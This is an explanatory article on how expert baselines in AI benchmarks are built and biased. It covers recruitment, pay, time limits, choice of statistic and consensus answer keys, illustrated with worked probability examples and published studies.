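# Expert Baselines in AI Evaluations: How Pay, Time Limits and Consensus Answer Keys Bias Comparisons

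## What an expert baseline is and what it is used to claim

An expert baseline is the measured performance of a group of qualified people on a test that an AI model has also taken. A model's score of 60% on a chemistry test means little on its own, since the questions may be ones that any graduate could answer or ones that most professors would get wrong. A score from working chemists on the same test supports a claim about how the model compares with experts. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientists' real requests to AI agents, recruited no such group and concedes that the models' distance from human performance is therefore unknown.

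Evaluators use expert baselines to support strong claims about AI. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an OpenAI model scored higher than any human subject expert on each of four tests of biological knowledge. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Both claims depend as much on the human participants as on the AI, but the participants usually get far less attention.

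### How the comparison works

A benchmark consists of a set of items, such as short questions, medical cases or day-long tasks, and a way to judge the answers. Closed questions are marked against an answer key. An outcome-based key is based on a proof, a measurement or a later event rather than opinion. A consensus key records what a panel of experts agrees on, which causes problems when other experts take the test. Open-ended work has no key, so graders judge it instead. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge and former journal editors compared reviews of unpublished research papers, some written by models and some by well-paid experts.

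To compare a model with human experts, evaluators recruit people, whom they call baseliners, to answer the same items as the model. They mark both sets of answers in the same way and subtract one score from the other. The resulting claim, such as "above expert level" or "outperforms doctors", rarely includes how they obtained the human score.

Occasionally a human baseline is assumed rather than measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI scores with human baselines on a range of benchmarks. Two of those baselines, for office tasks and for household chores done by robots, are set at 100% because people routinely do such tasks. That is reasonable for a chore like folding laundry, but assumed baselines should be listed separately from measured ones.

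### Five choices behind a human score

Researchers have to decide who counts as an expert. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, that the word leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, 74.4% of the baseliners held doctorates, 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% had bachelor's degrees, and the researchers matched each person's field to the questions. Microsoft's comparison group was general physicians, who worked on complex cases that many of them would in practice refer to a specialist. The labels given to comparison groups can also mislead. Barton (2026) reported in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that AI now outperforms "junior accountants", but the 12 participants were all licensed and averaged about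 five and a half years of experience. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a claim to exceed "human" performance can succeed because researchers quietly chose a favourable reference class.

Pay also matters, both the amount and the rule for earning it. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each puzzle they solved. A small subset still clicked through with minimal engagement. Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, also combined a fixed 90 minutes with $5 per solution, a bonus meant to encourage effort. But *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that a participant who wants to earn the most under this rule should abandon hard puzzles quickly and look for easy ones.

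The third choice is how much time and which tools people get, and it can reverse a result. *K-Bench* recounts that in RE-Bench, a 2024 set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents outscored human experts when both had two hours but scored lower than the experts when both had eight. Some evaluators use human working time as the unit of measurement and rate a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Tools affect what a "human" score measures. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the tasks consist of building AI agents for business users, two people attempted each task under a soft four-hour limit with an AI coding assistant, so their scores measure people working with AI. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, gave its 24 baseliners the same AI coder as the models under test but did not allow them to use AI to design experiments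 or interpret the results.

Human elicitation is what evaluators do to get people to perform near their best, through pay, time, tools, instructions and practice. Developers put great effort into eliciting good performance from models, but evaluators often put less into eliciting it from people.

The designers of an evaluation also choose its answer key. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 practitioners predicted the results of 50 A/B tests, which are online experiments that compare two versions of a page or product. Scored against the actual results, the practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. If the answer key had been their majority vote instead, that vote would have scored 50 out of 50 by construction.

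The last of the five choices is the statistic. It is the easiest to overlook because it is made after the data are collected and can be changed without collecting more.

### One test, several expert scores

Suppose five experts take a 20-question multiple-choice test. Expert A gets 17 right, B and C get 13 each, D gets 12 and E gets 5. All five answer questions 1 to 3 correctly. Four experts get each of questions 4 to 8 right, three get each of questions 9 to 15, two get question 16, and one gets each of questions 17 and 18. Nobody gets 19 or 20 right. A model takes the same test and gets 14 right, or 70%.

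| Statistic | Calculation | Expert score | The model, at 70%, is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 correct answers over 5 people, or 12 each | 60% | above |
| Median | the middle score, 13 | 65% | above |
| 80th percentile | a point between 13 and 17 | 69% or 81% | above or below |
| Panel vote | 15 questions where at least three experts are right | 75% | below |
| Best individual | expert A's 17 | 85% | below |
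| Any expert correct | 18 questions that at least one expert gets | 90% | below |

Every figure in the table is correct, but an evaluator can use the same answer sheets to claim that the model beats experts by ten points, using their mean score, or trails them by fifteen, using the best individual score. With only five people, the 80th percentile falls between two of their scores. Two common formulas place it at 13.8 and 16.2 correct answers, so the model's 14 is above the percentile under one formula and below it under the other.

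Expert E may work in a neighbouring field or have lost interest partway through. Excluding E raises the mean from 60% to 69% but leaves the median at 65%. This is a reason to use the median in small groups, but it doesn't justify waiting until after seeing E's score to decide whether E belongs in the group.

The panel vote, the simplest form of panel baseline, beats four of the five individuals because their mistakes fall on different questions. Voting often helps, but not always, and the A/B-test practitioners' vote did no better than they did individually.

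Published baselines differ by as much as the invented ones. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report issued with an earlier model, gives two expert baselines for one multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, a median of 57% and a consensus score of 80%. Every model in the comparison beat the median but none beat the consensus score, so whether those models were "above expert level" depended only on which baseline one used.

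A single mathematics competition at MIT produced four human baselines, ranging from 19% to about 52%. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the competition, in which eight teams of four or five people spent 4.5 hours on 23 questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 very hard problems. The average team solved 19% of the questions, and at least one team solved 35%. The leading model on the benchmark at the time, o4-mini-medium, scored 22% on the same questions. Epoch AI thought the average was too low, since no team had a specialist in all four of the advanced fields, and the any-team figure too generous, since it gave people eight attempts at each question and the model one. The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark (70% against 40%), and reweighting the results to correct for this raised the two human figures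 to about 30% and 52%. But the same correction predicted that the model would score about 37% on the full benchmark, where it had actually scored 19%, so the post doubts the adjustment.

ARC-AGI-2's leaderboard listed humans at 100%, which meant that at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each puzzle had solved it at least in part. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that the average participant solved at most about 53% of the relevant puzzles. The designers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, so the 100% follows from the selection rule. The same rule would remove questions 17 to 20 from the invented test and give the experts a score of 100%, though the average expert would answer only 72.5% of the remaining questions correctly.

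Ranking a model among people has the same problem. *ALE-Bench* (2025) uses programming contests where entrants compete to find the best approximate solution. The model o4-mini-high ranked in the top 11.8% of human contestants by contest rating but only in the top 22.3% by average performance.

### Three questions a baseline can answer

Which of these statistics is right depends on what the evaluator wants to know, for example what experts typically do, what they can do at their best, or what a particular job or threat requires.

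A study of typical performance should test ordinary practitioners under ordinary conditions and report something like a median, which may be unflattering. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, revisited data from a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with physicians' replies on the forum Reddit. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211, and some of the physicians' replies were a single curt line. This is a fair picture of what a patient gets from a free forum, but a poor guide to what a doctor can do with a paid half-hour and a reason to be thorough. But Collins makes the good point that people who argue about replacing doctors tend to imagine an ideal physician, when the real alternative is the range of physicians there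 are.

An evaluator has to spend money to learn what experts can do at their best. *TasteVal* gave each baseliner 4 to 16 paid hours to study the relevant field before starting, had at least two people attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the expert baseline. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, let champion debaters and other skilled persuaders choose their issues, research them in advance and practise live for hours, with cash bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems still persuaded people more reliably, and the study's design, as intended, makes it hard to attribute that result to a lack of human effort.

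The level of skill that matters for a job or a threat need not match any group's average. OpenAI's biology tests help decide whether a model could meaningfully help a novice who wants to cause severe harm. For one of these tests, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cites a mean expert score of 22.1% but sets its warning threshold at 31%, an estimate of the 80th percentile of experts. That threshold is a judgement about how much skill would be worrying, expressed as a level of expert performance. McCaslin and colleagues add that the time allowed in such tests should often resemble what a real attacker would have, which may be quite different from an ordinary working day.

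A design that is fair for one of these purposes can be unfair for another. After coaching, the experts in the persuasion study could tie with an AI that Hackenburg and colleagues had restricted to human speed and human-length messages. That restriction is essential for testing whether AI makes better arguments word for word, but it makes no sense for judging the threat from a political campaign run by chatbots, because no campaign would slow its chatbots down.

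The accounting study has the same problem, though less obviously. The accountants averaged about 37% and the best reached about 90%, while the AI model scored 100% on all 20 attempts. But the task writers had originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, with hidden requirements that compounded, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. They expected only 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company. Barton acknowledges that the tasks cover only part of the job. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well accountants do accounting, though they are good evidence of how accountants perform alone on unfamiliar files with hidden requirements.

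*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single "expert" point with a scale that covers the whole human population. It defines the level of a question as L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B is a base estimated from test data. If B is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer sits at level 2. This would make scores on different tests comparable, but it requires an estimate of p for people who never took the test, which the researchers get by having a language model extrapolate from narrower samples. A comparison with the whole population would also be of little use to a hospital choosing between a model and a cardiologist.

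### Bias in the human–model gap

Bias here means a systematic error in the measured gap between the model and the experts, where the gap is the model's score minus the experts' score. A design's bias is the average gap it would produce over many repetitions, minus the correct gap for the question the evaluator is asking. Positive bias makes the model look better relative to the experts than it is, and negative bias makes it look worse.

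Because bias is defined here as an error in the gap between the model's score and the experts', an error that lowers both scores equally doesn't count. If question 20 in the invented test has a wrong key and everyone loses a point, all the scores are too low but the difference between them is right. Bias is also separate from chance. The five invented experts' scores vary so much that their mean of 60% has a standard error of about ten points, as large as the model's lead. Five hundred similar experts would reduce that to about one point, but if they were all underpaid and hurried, their mean would still only measure how well experts do under those conditions.

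When a study doesn't get the best performance out of its human experts, the comparison is biased in the model's favour. In a safety report this overstates the risk, as McCaslin and colleagues warn, which is one reason their standard has developers disclose how they timed and motivated people. In an advertisement it overstates the product's abilities. The bias favours the humans instead when they get several attempts and the model gets one, or when the organisers pick questions to suit them. Both biases can occur in one study. In Epoch AI's competition, the 4.5-hour limit probably held the teams back, but the organisers had tailored the advanced questions to the participants' fields, and it is impossible to tell from the published scores which effect was larger.

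## How answer keys made from expert agreement behave in theory

A consensus key can bias a comparison even if the experts are well paid and have all the time they want. When the panel behind the key gets a question wrong, a test-taker who answers it correctly loses the mark. Random mistakes do fairly mild damage, but if some test-takers tend to make the same mistakes as the panel, the scores can put people and models in the wrong order.

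### The scoring formula

Consider a test on which every question has two possible answers. The key is right with probability q and a test-taker with probability p. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in the key gives no hint about whether the test-taker is wrong on the same question. The test-taker earns a mark in two ways. Both may be right, with probability pq, or both may be wrong, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), since two wrong answers to a two-choice question must match. The expected score is

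s = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1).

If two test-takers have true accuracies p₁ and p₂, their expected scores differ by (p₁ − p₂)(2q − 1), because the (1 − q) term cancels. A key that is right 90% of the time turns a true lead of ten points into eight, and a key that is right 75% of the time turns it into five. The factor 2q − 1 is positive whenever the key is right more than half the time, so independent key errors shrink the expected gap without reversing it. This bias towards a tie works against the model when it is really ahead and in its favour when it is behind.

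The effect is smaller when questions have more answer options. If a question has K options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong ones, two wrong answers match with probability 1/(K − 1), and the factor becomes (Kq − 1)/(K − 1). With four options and a key that is right 90% of the time, a ten-point lead shrinks to about 8.7 points. Real wrong answers are seldom spread so evenly, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others.

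### Five experts who are each right 70% of the time

Suppose five experts answer two-choice questions, each is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and their majority vote becomes the key. The key is right whenever at least three of them are:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.837.

| Test-taker | True accuracy | Calculation | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh expert, not on the panel | 70% | 0.7 × 0.837 + 0.3 × 0.163 | 63.5% |
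| Model that reproduces another such panel's majority | 83.7% | 0.837² + 0.163² | 72.7% |
| Panel member whose own vote is in the key | 70% | 0.7 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 0.348 | 74.6% |
| Model that knows every true answer | 100% | right whenever the key is | 83.7% |
| Model that predicts the key | 83.7% if it predicts perfectly | matches the key by design | up to 100% |

A panel member agrees with the majority if at least two of the other four members vote the same way. That happens 91.6% of the time when the member is right and 34.8% of the time when the member is wrong.

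The panel member outscores the fresh expert by 11 points without knowing any more. This advantage is large enough to reverse a result. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 70.2% against this key, four points below the panel members, even though its true accuracy is ten points higher than theirs.

The 83.7% in the fourth row is the test's accuracy ceiling, the score above which gains no longer show more knowledge. Auditors have tried to estimate this figure for real tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the panel's errors are independent accidents, nobody can predict them, so the best guess at what the key contains is the true answer. A model can then score above 83.7% over a long test only if the key has leaked. If the errors are predictable, as expert errors often are, a model can also pass the ceiling by learning to reproduce them.

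### Leave-one-out scoring

The standard way to correct for the panel member's unearned 11 points is leave-one-out scoring, in which evaluators mark each member against a key made only from the other members' votes. With five experts, each key comes from four votes, which can tie. If a coin toss settles ties, the four-person key is right 78.4% of the time, the same as a three-person key, and each member scores 61.4%.

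That is two points below the fresh expert's 63.5%, because a smaller panel makes a worse key. An evaluator who marks the experts against four-person keys but the model against the full five-person key therefore gives the model a small advantage. Marking the model against each of the five four-person keys and averaging the results removes this advantage.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It compares the model with each annotator, and the model passes if it does significantly better than a set margin against at least half of them. A successor, *AltRA-Test* (2026), doesn't require the same people to label every item. It draws several human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's answer, and checks whether the answers still agree with each other about as well as before.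 Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in about half of the set-ups. A model does better on both tests when it agrees with what people have in common, which can include their mistakes.

### When test-takers share the key's mistakes

A shared error is a mistake that the key's authors and a test-taker make together, so that the test-taker gets the mark. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which two test-takers are both wrong as the product of their error rates plus a term for the correlation ρ between their errors. Adding the same term for the questions on which both are right gives a fuller version of the scoring formula:

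s = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

For the fresh expert above, a correlation of 0.3 with the key's errors would add about ten points, nearly as much as having a vote in the key. The overlap in errors can vary widely at the same levels of accuracy. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two test-takers with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors are independent, and on as many as 5% if the weaker one misses every question the better one misses.

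Medical researchers have long had this problem because they often have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* works through a case in which the new test detects 80% of infections and the old one detects 50%. The comparison gives the correct figure of 80% for the new test if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if the errors have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients.

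Foody (2023) simulated a more extreme case in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*. The classifier was no better than a coin toss, and the reference was wrong on 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. Both were right on 50% of cases and both were wrong on 30%, so they agreed on 80%. A perfect classifier would agree with the same reference on only 70% of cases.

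Such inflation does less harm to a comparison, because most of it cancels if the model and the experts share the key's errors to the same degree. In simulations of pairs of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that the estimated difference was strongly biased only when one test's errors closely tracked the reference's and the other's did not. So to judge a comparison that uses a consensus key, we need to know whether the model shares the key's errors more than a fresh expert does.

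### Adding misconceptions to the test

Suppose only 80 of the questions on a 100-question test are like the ones above. On the other 20, most of the field holds the same misconception, so each expert has an 80% chance of answering wrong. The five-person majority is then right on only 5.8% of those 20 questions. Two models take the test. One, the truth-knower, always gives the true answer. The other, the consensus-predictor, gives the answer most of the field would give, so it is right on the 80 ordinary questions and wrong on the other 20.

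| Test-taker | True accuracy | Score on ordinary questions | Score on misconceptions | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh expert | 60% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 66.1% |
| Truth-knower | 100% | 83.7% | 5.8% | 68.1% |
| Consensus-predictor | 80% | 83.7% | 94.2% | 85.8% |

The consensus-predictor scores almost 18 points higher than the truth-knower, though its true accuracy is 20 points lower. The truth-knower's real lead of 40 points over the expert shrinks to two, and if misconceptions made up more than about 22% of the test, the expert would score higher. The original formula still holds. On the misconceptions, q is 0.058, so 2q − 1 is −0.88, and the key reverses the gaps in accuracy.

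Leave-one-out scoring does not help, because the fresh expert did not vote on the answer key. The kind of agreement test described above does not help either. In this example, two experts agree with each other on 60% of the questions, and the truth-knower also agrees with an expert on 60%. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that knows every answer from another ordinary expert, and the consensus-predictor scores higher than both, at 72%.

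### The jury theorem and its condition

The usual defence of a consensus key is that a group is more reliable than its members. The classic argument for this is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version that assumes each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters' successes are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the group grows from one odd size to the next. If each expert is right 70% of the time, the majority's key is right 78.4% of the time with three experts, 83.7% with five, 92.2% with eleven and 97.4% with twenty-one.

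Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a secret ballot does not guarantee it. Voters who never speak to one another may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room can affect them all. Experts in one field clearly share such influences, since they have read the same textbooks and often trained in the same few departments.

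One way to try to meet the theorem's independence condition is to look at one kind of question at a time, which holds the common causes fixed. Among questions with the same misleading textbook passage behind them, the experts' remaining errors may well be independent. But the experts are also wrong more often than right on those questions, so the competence condition fails. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, which is why the misconceptions above do so much harm. Enlarging the panel makes the key worse on these questions. A single expert is right 20% of the time, a majority of five 5.8% and a majority of eleven 1.2%.

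Over the whole 100-question test, the key still improves as the panel grows, from 68.1% correct with five experts to 74.0% with eleven. Adding more experts cannot raise its accuracy above 80% unless some of them were trained differently.

### Weighting the experts

A majority vote gives weak and strong experts equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rate without knowing the true answers. Its examples were medical records, in which several clinicians may record the same fact about a patient differently.

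The method starts from a provisional key, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each rater departs from it, separately for each possible answer. It then recomputes the probability of each answer to each question, giving more weight to raters who departed from the key less often. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. If a rater answers two-choice questions correctly with probability p, whichever answer is correct, the proper weight for that rater's vote is log(p/(1 − p)). For example, if three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. Their weights are about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the first rater outvotes the other two together, and the weighted key is right 90% of the time.

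The gain disappears when the raters are equally good, as in the five-expert panel, because the weighted vote is then the same as the majority vote. The gain also depends on having enough answers from each rater. If an expert answers 20 questions and gets 70% right, their estimated accuracy has a standard error of about ten percentage points even if the true answers are known, which is a weak basis for overruling colleagues. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the method's error rate is exponentially small under its assumptions, but finds pitfalls when comparing it with a majority vote.

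According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the model's key assumption is that raters' responses are independent given the true answer. When raters share a misconception, the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are reliable and rates anyone who disagrees as less reliable.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* shows this in a related family of medical models. The simulated blood tests tended to give the same result in infected patients, but the model treated them as independent. The stronger the dependence, the more the model underestimated the specificity of a separate laboratory culture test, meaning how reliably it cleared uninfected people. Like the culture test, an expert who avoids a common error can be rated as less accurate than they are.

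### Why agreement between annotators is not a ceiling

Many machine-learning researchers treat the rate at which two annotators agree as the highest score a model could reach. By this reasoning, if experts agree with each other only 58% of the time, a model that agrees with them 65% of the time must be exploiting a flaw in the data.

If two experts each answer 70% of two-choice questions correctly and make errors independently, they agree with each other on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the questions. A model that answers every question correctly agrees with each of them on 70%. The experts disagree with each other on 42% of the questions, although each is wrong on only 30%.

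Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between annotators limits how well a model can score. Two artificial annotators labelled items with some randomness, and a simple model learned from their labels. The annotators matched each other with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.58, while the model matched them with 0.67. In further simulations, the model often stayed ahead when the annotators had different standards, but it could fall behind if it lacked information they were using. They also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems scoring above their annotators' agreement. They found that agreement still predicts performance, since noisy labels are harder for everyone to match, and this may be why the idea of a ceiling has lasted.

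A score above the human agreement rate is still hard to interpret. Suppose a model agrees with those experts 65% of the time. It could be right 87.5% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, or only 70% of the time, like the experts, with errors that have a correlation of about 0.17 with theirs. Both cases produce the same agreement figures, so telling them apart requires outside evidence about which answers are true.

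### The dispute over emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists argued about much of this two decades before anyone gave such tests to language models. In the 1990s John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso developed tests of emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise emotions and reason about them. Nobody can prove or measure how much happiness a photographed face expresses, so the three used consensus scoring, which takes a large group's answers as the key.

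Barchard and Russell describe the two main versions of consensus scoring in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*. If 60% of the group calls a face sad, 20% scared, 15% angry and 5% happy, mode scoring gives one point for "sad" and nothing for any other answer. Proportion scoring gives 0.60 for "sad", 0.20 for "scared" and so on.

In 2001 Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews objected that such a test might measure conformity. If typical answers are correct by definition, someone unusually good at reading emotions loses marks whenever that skill leads to an unusual answer. They also scored the same people against the general consensus and against expert judgements. The general factors from the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.26, much lower than they should have if both keys measured the same ability.

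The test's developers, Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, replied the same year in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence*. They pointed out that the "experts" behind the low figure were two of the test's own authors, working on an early version. For a newer test they had recruited 21 members of a society of emotion researchers. They scored more than 2,000 people by both the expert consensus and the general consensus, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98.

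Mayer and colleagues also defended consensus keys on theoretical grounds. They distinguished convergent thinking, the ability to find a correct answer, from conventional thinking, which is a limited outlook. Reading tests, too, reward people for seeing the same point in a passage as everyone else, and this isn't usually considered conformity. The researchers accepted that a consensus can be wrong, as when many people believe that heavier objects fall faster. But they argued that emotions are different, because emotional meanings depend partly on how people in general react, and an expert on emotions is someone who reads that general reaction unusually well.

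This argument is good for questions such as what most people would feel after an insult, where the typical answer is correct or close to it. It is much weaker for questions about causes. Their own example was why a bully beats up another child. The popular answer was low self-esteem, but more recent research suggested that bullies tend to think rather well of themselves. The correlation of 0.98 can't settle such cases, because it shows only that the two keys agree, and it would be just as high if the public and the experts shared a misconception. In their rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, the critics acknowledged that the methods agreed better but still found the scoring problematic.

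Barchard and Russell later found that in mode scoring, when a small group's most common answer differs from a large group's, the large group usually determines the key and the small group loses marks. They note that this is absurd when the experts are the small group. The same thing can happen within an expert panel, for example when two cardiologists and five general physicians answer a question about the heart.

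Proportion scoring is not necessarily biased in this way, but it shrinks the gaps between scores more than a majority key does. On the ordinary questions in the five-expert example, the fresh expert would average 58% and the test-taker who knows the truth would average 70%. That is a gap of 12 points, compared with 20 under the majority key.

The test's developers have since replaced consensus scoring with what they call veridical scoring, described in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025). Eight psychologists who had published on emotion received scoring manuals summarising the research and judged every answer option. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped the six of the original 159 questions that had no clear answer. Tying the answers to published evidence is an improvement because it gives the panel a chance to discover that a shared belief is false.

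Dropping contested questions can backfire if nothing else is done. If the five invented experts kept only the questions they answered unanimously, about 20 of the 100 would survive. Questions involving a common misconception would rise from 20% to 32% of the test, and the key's accuracy would fall slightly, from 68.1% to 66.6%. The filter removes questions on which the experts' answers vary, but experts who share a misconception tend to choose the same wrong answer, so those questions are more likely to stay.

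### Why a language model might resemble a panel

A language model learns from the writing of a vast number of people, so its most probable answer may work like the result of a vote. *Transcendence* (2024) formalises this idea for models trained to imitate experts. Such a model learns how often the experts choose each option, and if it picks answers at those same rates, it performs like an average expert. Lowering the model's temperature setting makes it choose its likelier answers more often, and the paper shows that this acts like a majority vote among the experts. The model can then outperform every expert if the option they jointly favour is better than what the best expert would choose.

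On the invented test, lowering a model's temperature has nearly the same effect as using the five-person panel. Suppose a model has learned that 70% of experts choose the right answer to an ordinary question. At a temperature of 1, it is right 70% of the time. At 0.5, the odds are squared and it is right 84.5% of the time, slightly more often than the panel. On the misconception questions, where only 20% of experts are right, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the model's accuracy to 5.9%, close to the panel's 5.8%. Such a model would have both the panel's reliability and its misconceptions, and both would raise its score against a consensus key.

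Real models learn from much more than expert opinion, and the most common answer in their training text may come from laypeople. Further training then changes which answers they tend to give. The theory is therefore a reason to suspect that models share errors with expert panels, but data are needed to show whether they do.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured how far language models converge by giving 105 of them 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Each model's leave-one-out score measured how surprising its answers were given the pooled answers of all the others. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees. The models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word at all. In 20 categories for which psychologists have recorded people's first responses, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's.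 For trees, 31% of people said "oak" first.

Part of this comes from how developers train models after the initial training on text. In one openly documented model, training on example conversations raised the share of answers that matched the field's most common answer from 23% to 54%. Before this training, the model already tended to rank that answer above its main rivals, which suggests that the training mostly strengthened an existing tendency.

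These results show that models resemble one another, but they are poor evidence that models resemble an expert panel. "Oak" and "elm" are both acceptable answers, so the prompts can't reveal shared errors. The people in the comparison were American undergraduates from around 2004, answering under a somewhat different procedure. Models and people also often converged on different answers. When Parikh gave each model one vote, the two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories with full human data. A model that follows the consensus of other models could therefore do badly against a key based on human consensus.

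Studies of questions with right answers are more relevant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The vote did poorly largely because the models' errors were not independent.

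What counts as an error can depend on convention. In one chemistry question from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in different units. All four were marked wrong, but they would have been marked right if the key's author had used the same convention as the models.

All of these studies compare models with other models, so they apply directly to answer keys that other models write or check. For a key made by human experts, the relevant correlation is between the model's errors and the panel's. Measuring it requires questions that have both a panel vote and an outcome-based answer. Evaluators could take the questions the panel's majority got wrong and count how often the model makes the same mistake, then do the same for experts who were not on the panel. The A/B tests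 described earlier would suit this well because the practitioners' majority vote was wrong on 26 of the 50.

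## Studies that score models and people against expert consensus

Published comparisons rarely measure whether a model shares the panel's mistakes more than other experts do, because researchers mostly rely on expert opinion when they have no better way to tell which answers are true. But readers can often make a good guess from who sat on the panel, who took the test and where the models' answers differed from the panel's.

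### Specialists' keys and ordinary test-takers

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five emotional intelligence tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with a human average of 56% from earlier studies in which the developers tried out the tests.

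Only some of the answers rest on expert opinion. One test covers how best to handle emotional situations, and its key comes from experts' ratings. Another covers what someone would feel in a given situation, and its developers derived the key from a psychological theory about which circumstances produce which emotions. A high score on either shows that a model can reproduce emotion researchers' views. This takes real knowledge, which most people lack, but it doesn't show whether the recommended response would calm an angry colleague. The models may also have seen the published tests in training, but that probably doesn't fully explain their scores, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions that people found about as hard as the originals.

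An older study with a similar design, *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt et al., 2024), gave five chatbots a situational judgement test, which asks how someone should respond to a difficult social situation. Three scored significantly higher than a group of 276 people, and their ratings of the possible responses were close to experts' ratings. The chatbots are long out of date, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

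In both studies, specialists supplied much of the answer key and non-specialists took the test. This favours anyone who has read the specialists' literature, as language models have. It would have been useful to also test specialists who had not helped write the key. If they had also scored about 81%, the models' lead over the public would be no larger than any specialist's.

### Partial credit for matching a panel of doctors

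Script concordance tests, which medical educators use to assess judgement under uncertainty, allow comparisons within one profession. Each question contains a description of a patient, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. The test-taker rates from −2 to +2 how strongly the new information counts against or in favour of that diagnosis or treatment.

Experienced doctors often disagree about this, so the test gives partial credit. An answer's score is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If nine of 15 panel members choose +1, four choose 0 and two choose +2, those answers are worth 1, 0.44 and 0.22 points.

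A test-taker who always picks the most popular answer scores 100%. A doctor whose opinions vary in the same way as the panel's would average only 75% on this question:

(9/15)(1) + (4/15)(4/9) + (2/15)(2/9) = 0.748.

A model that had learned to predict the panel's answers could therefore score 25 points higher than the doctors it was imitating without being any better at medicine.

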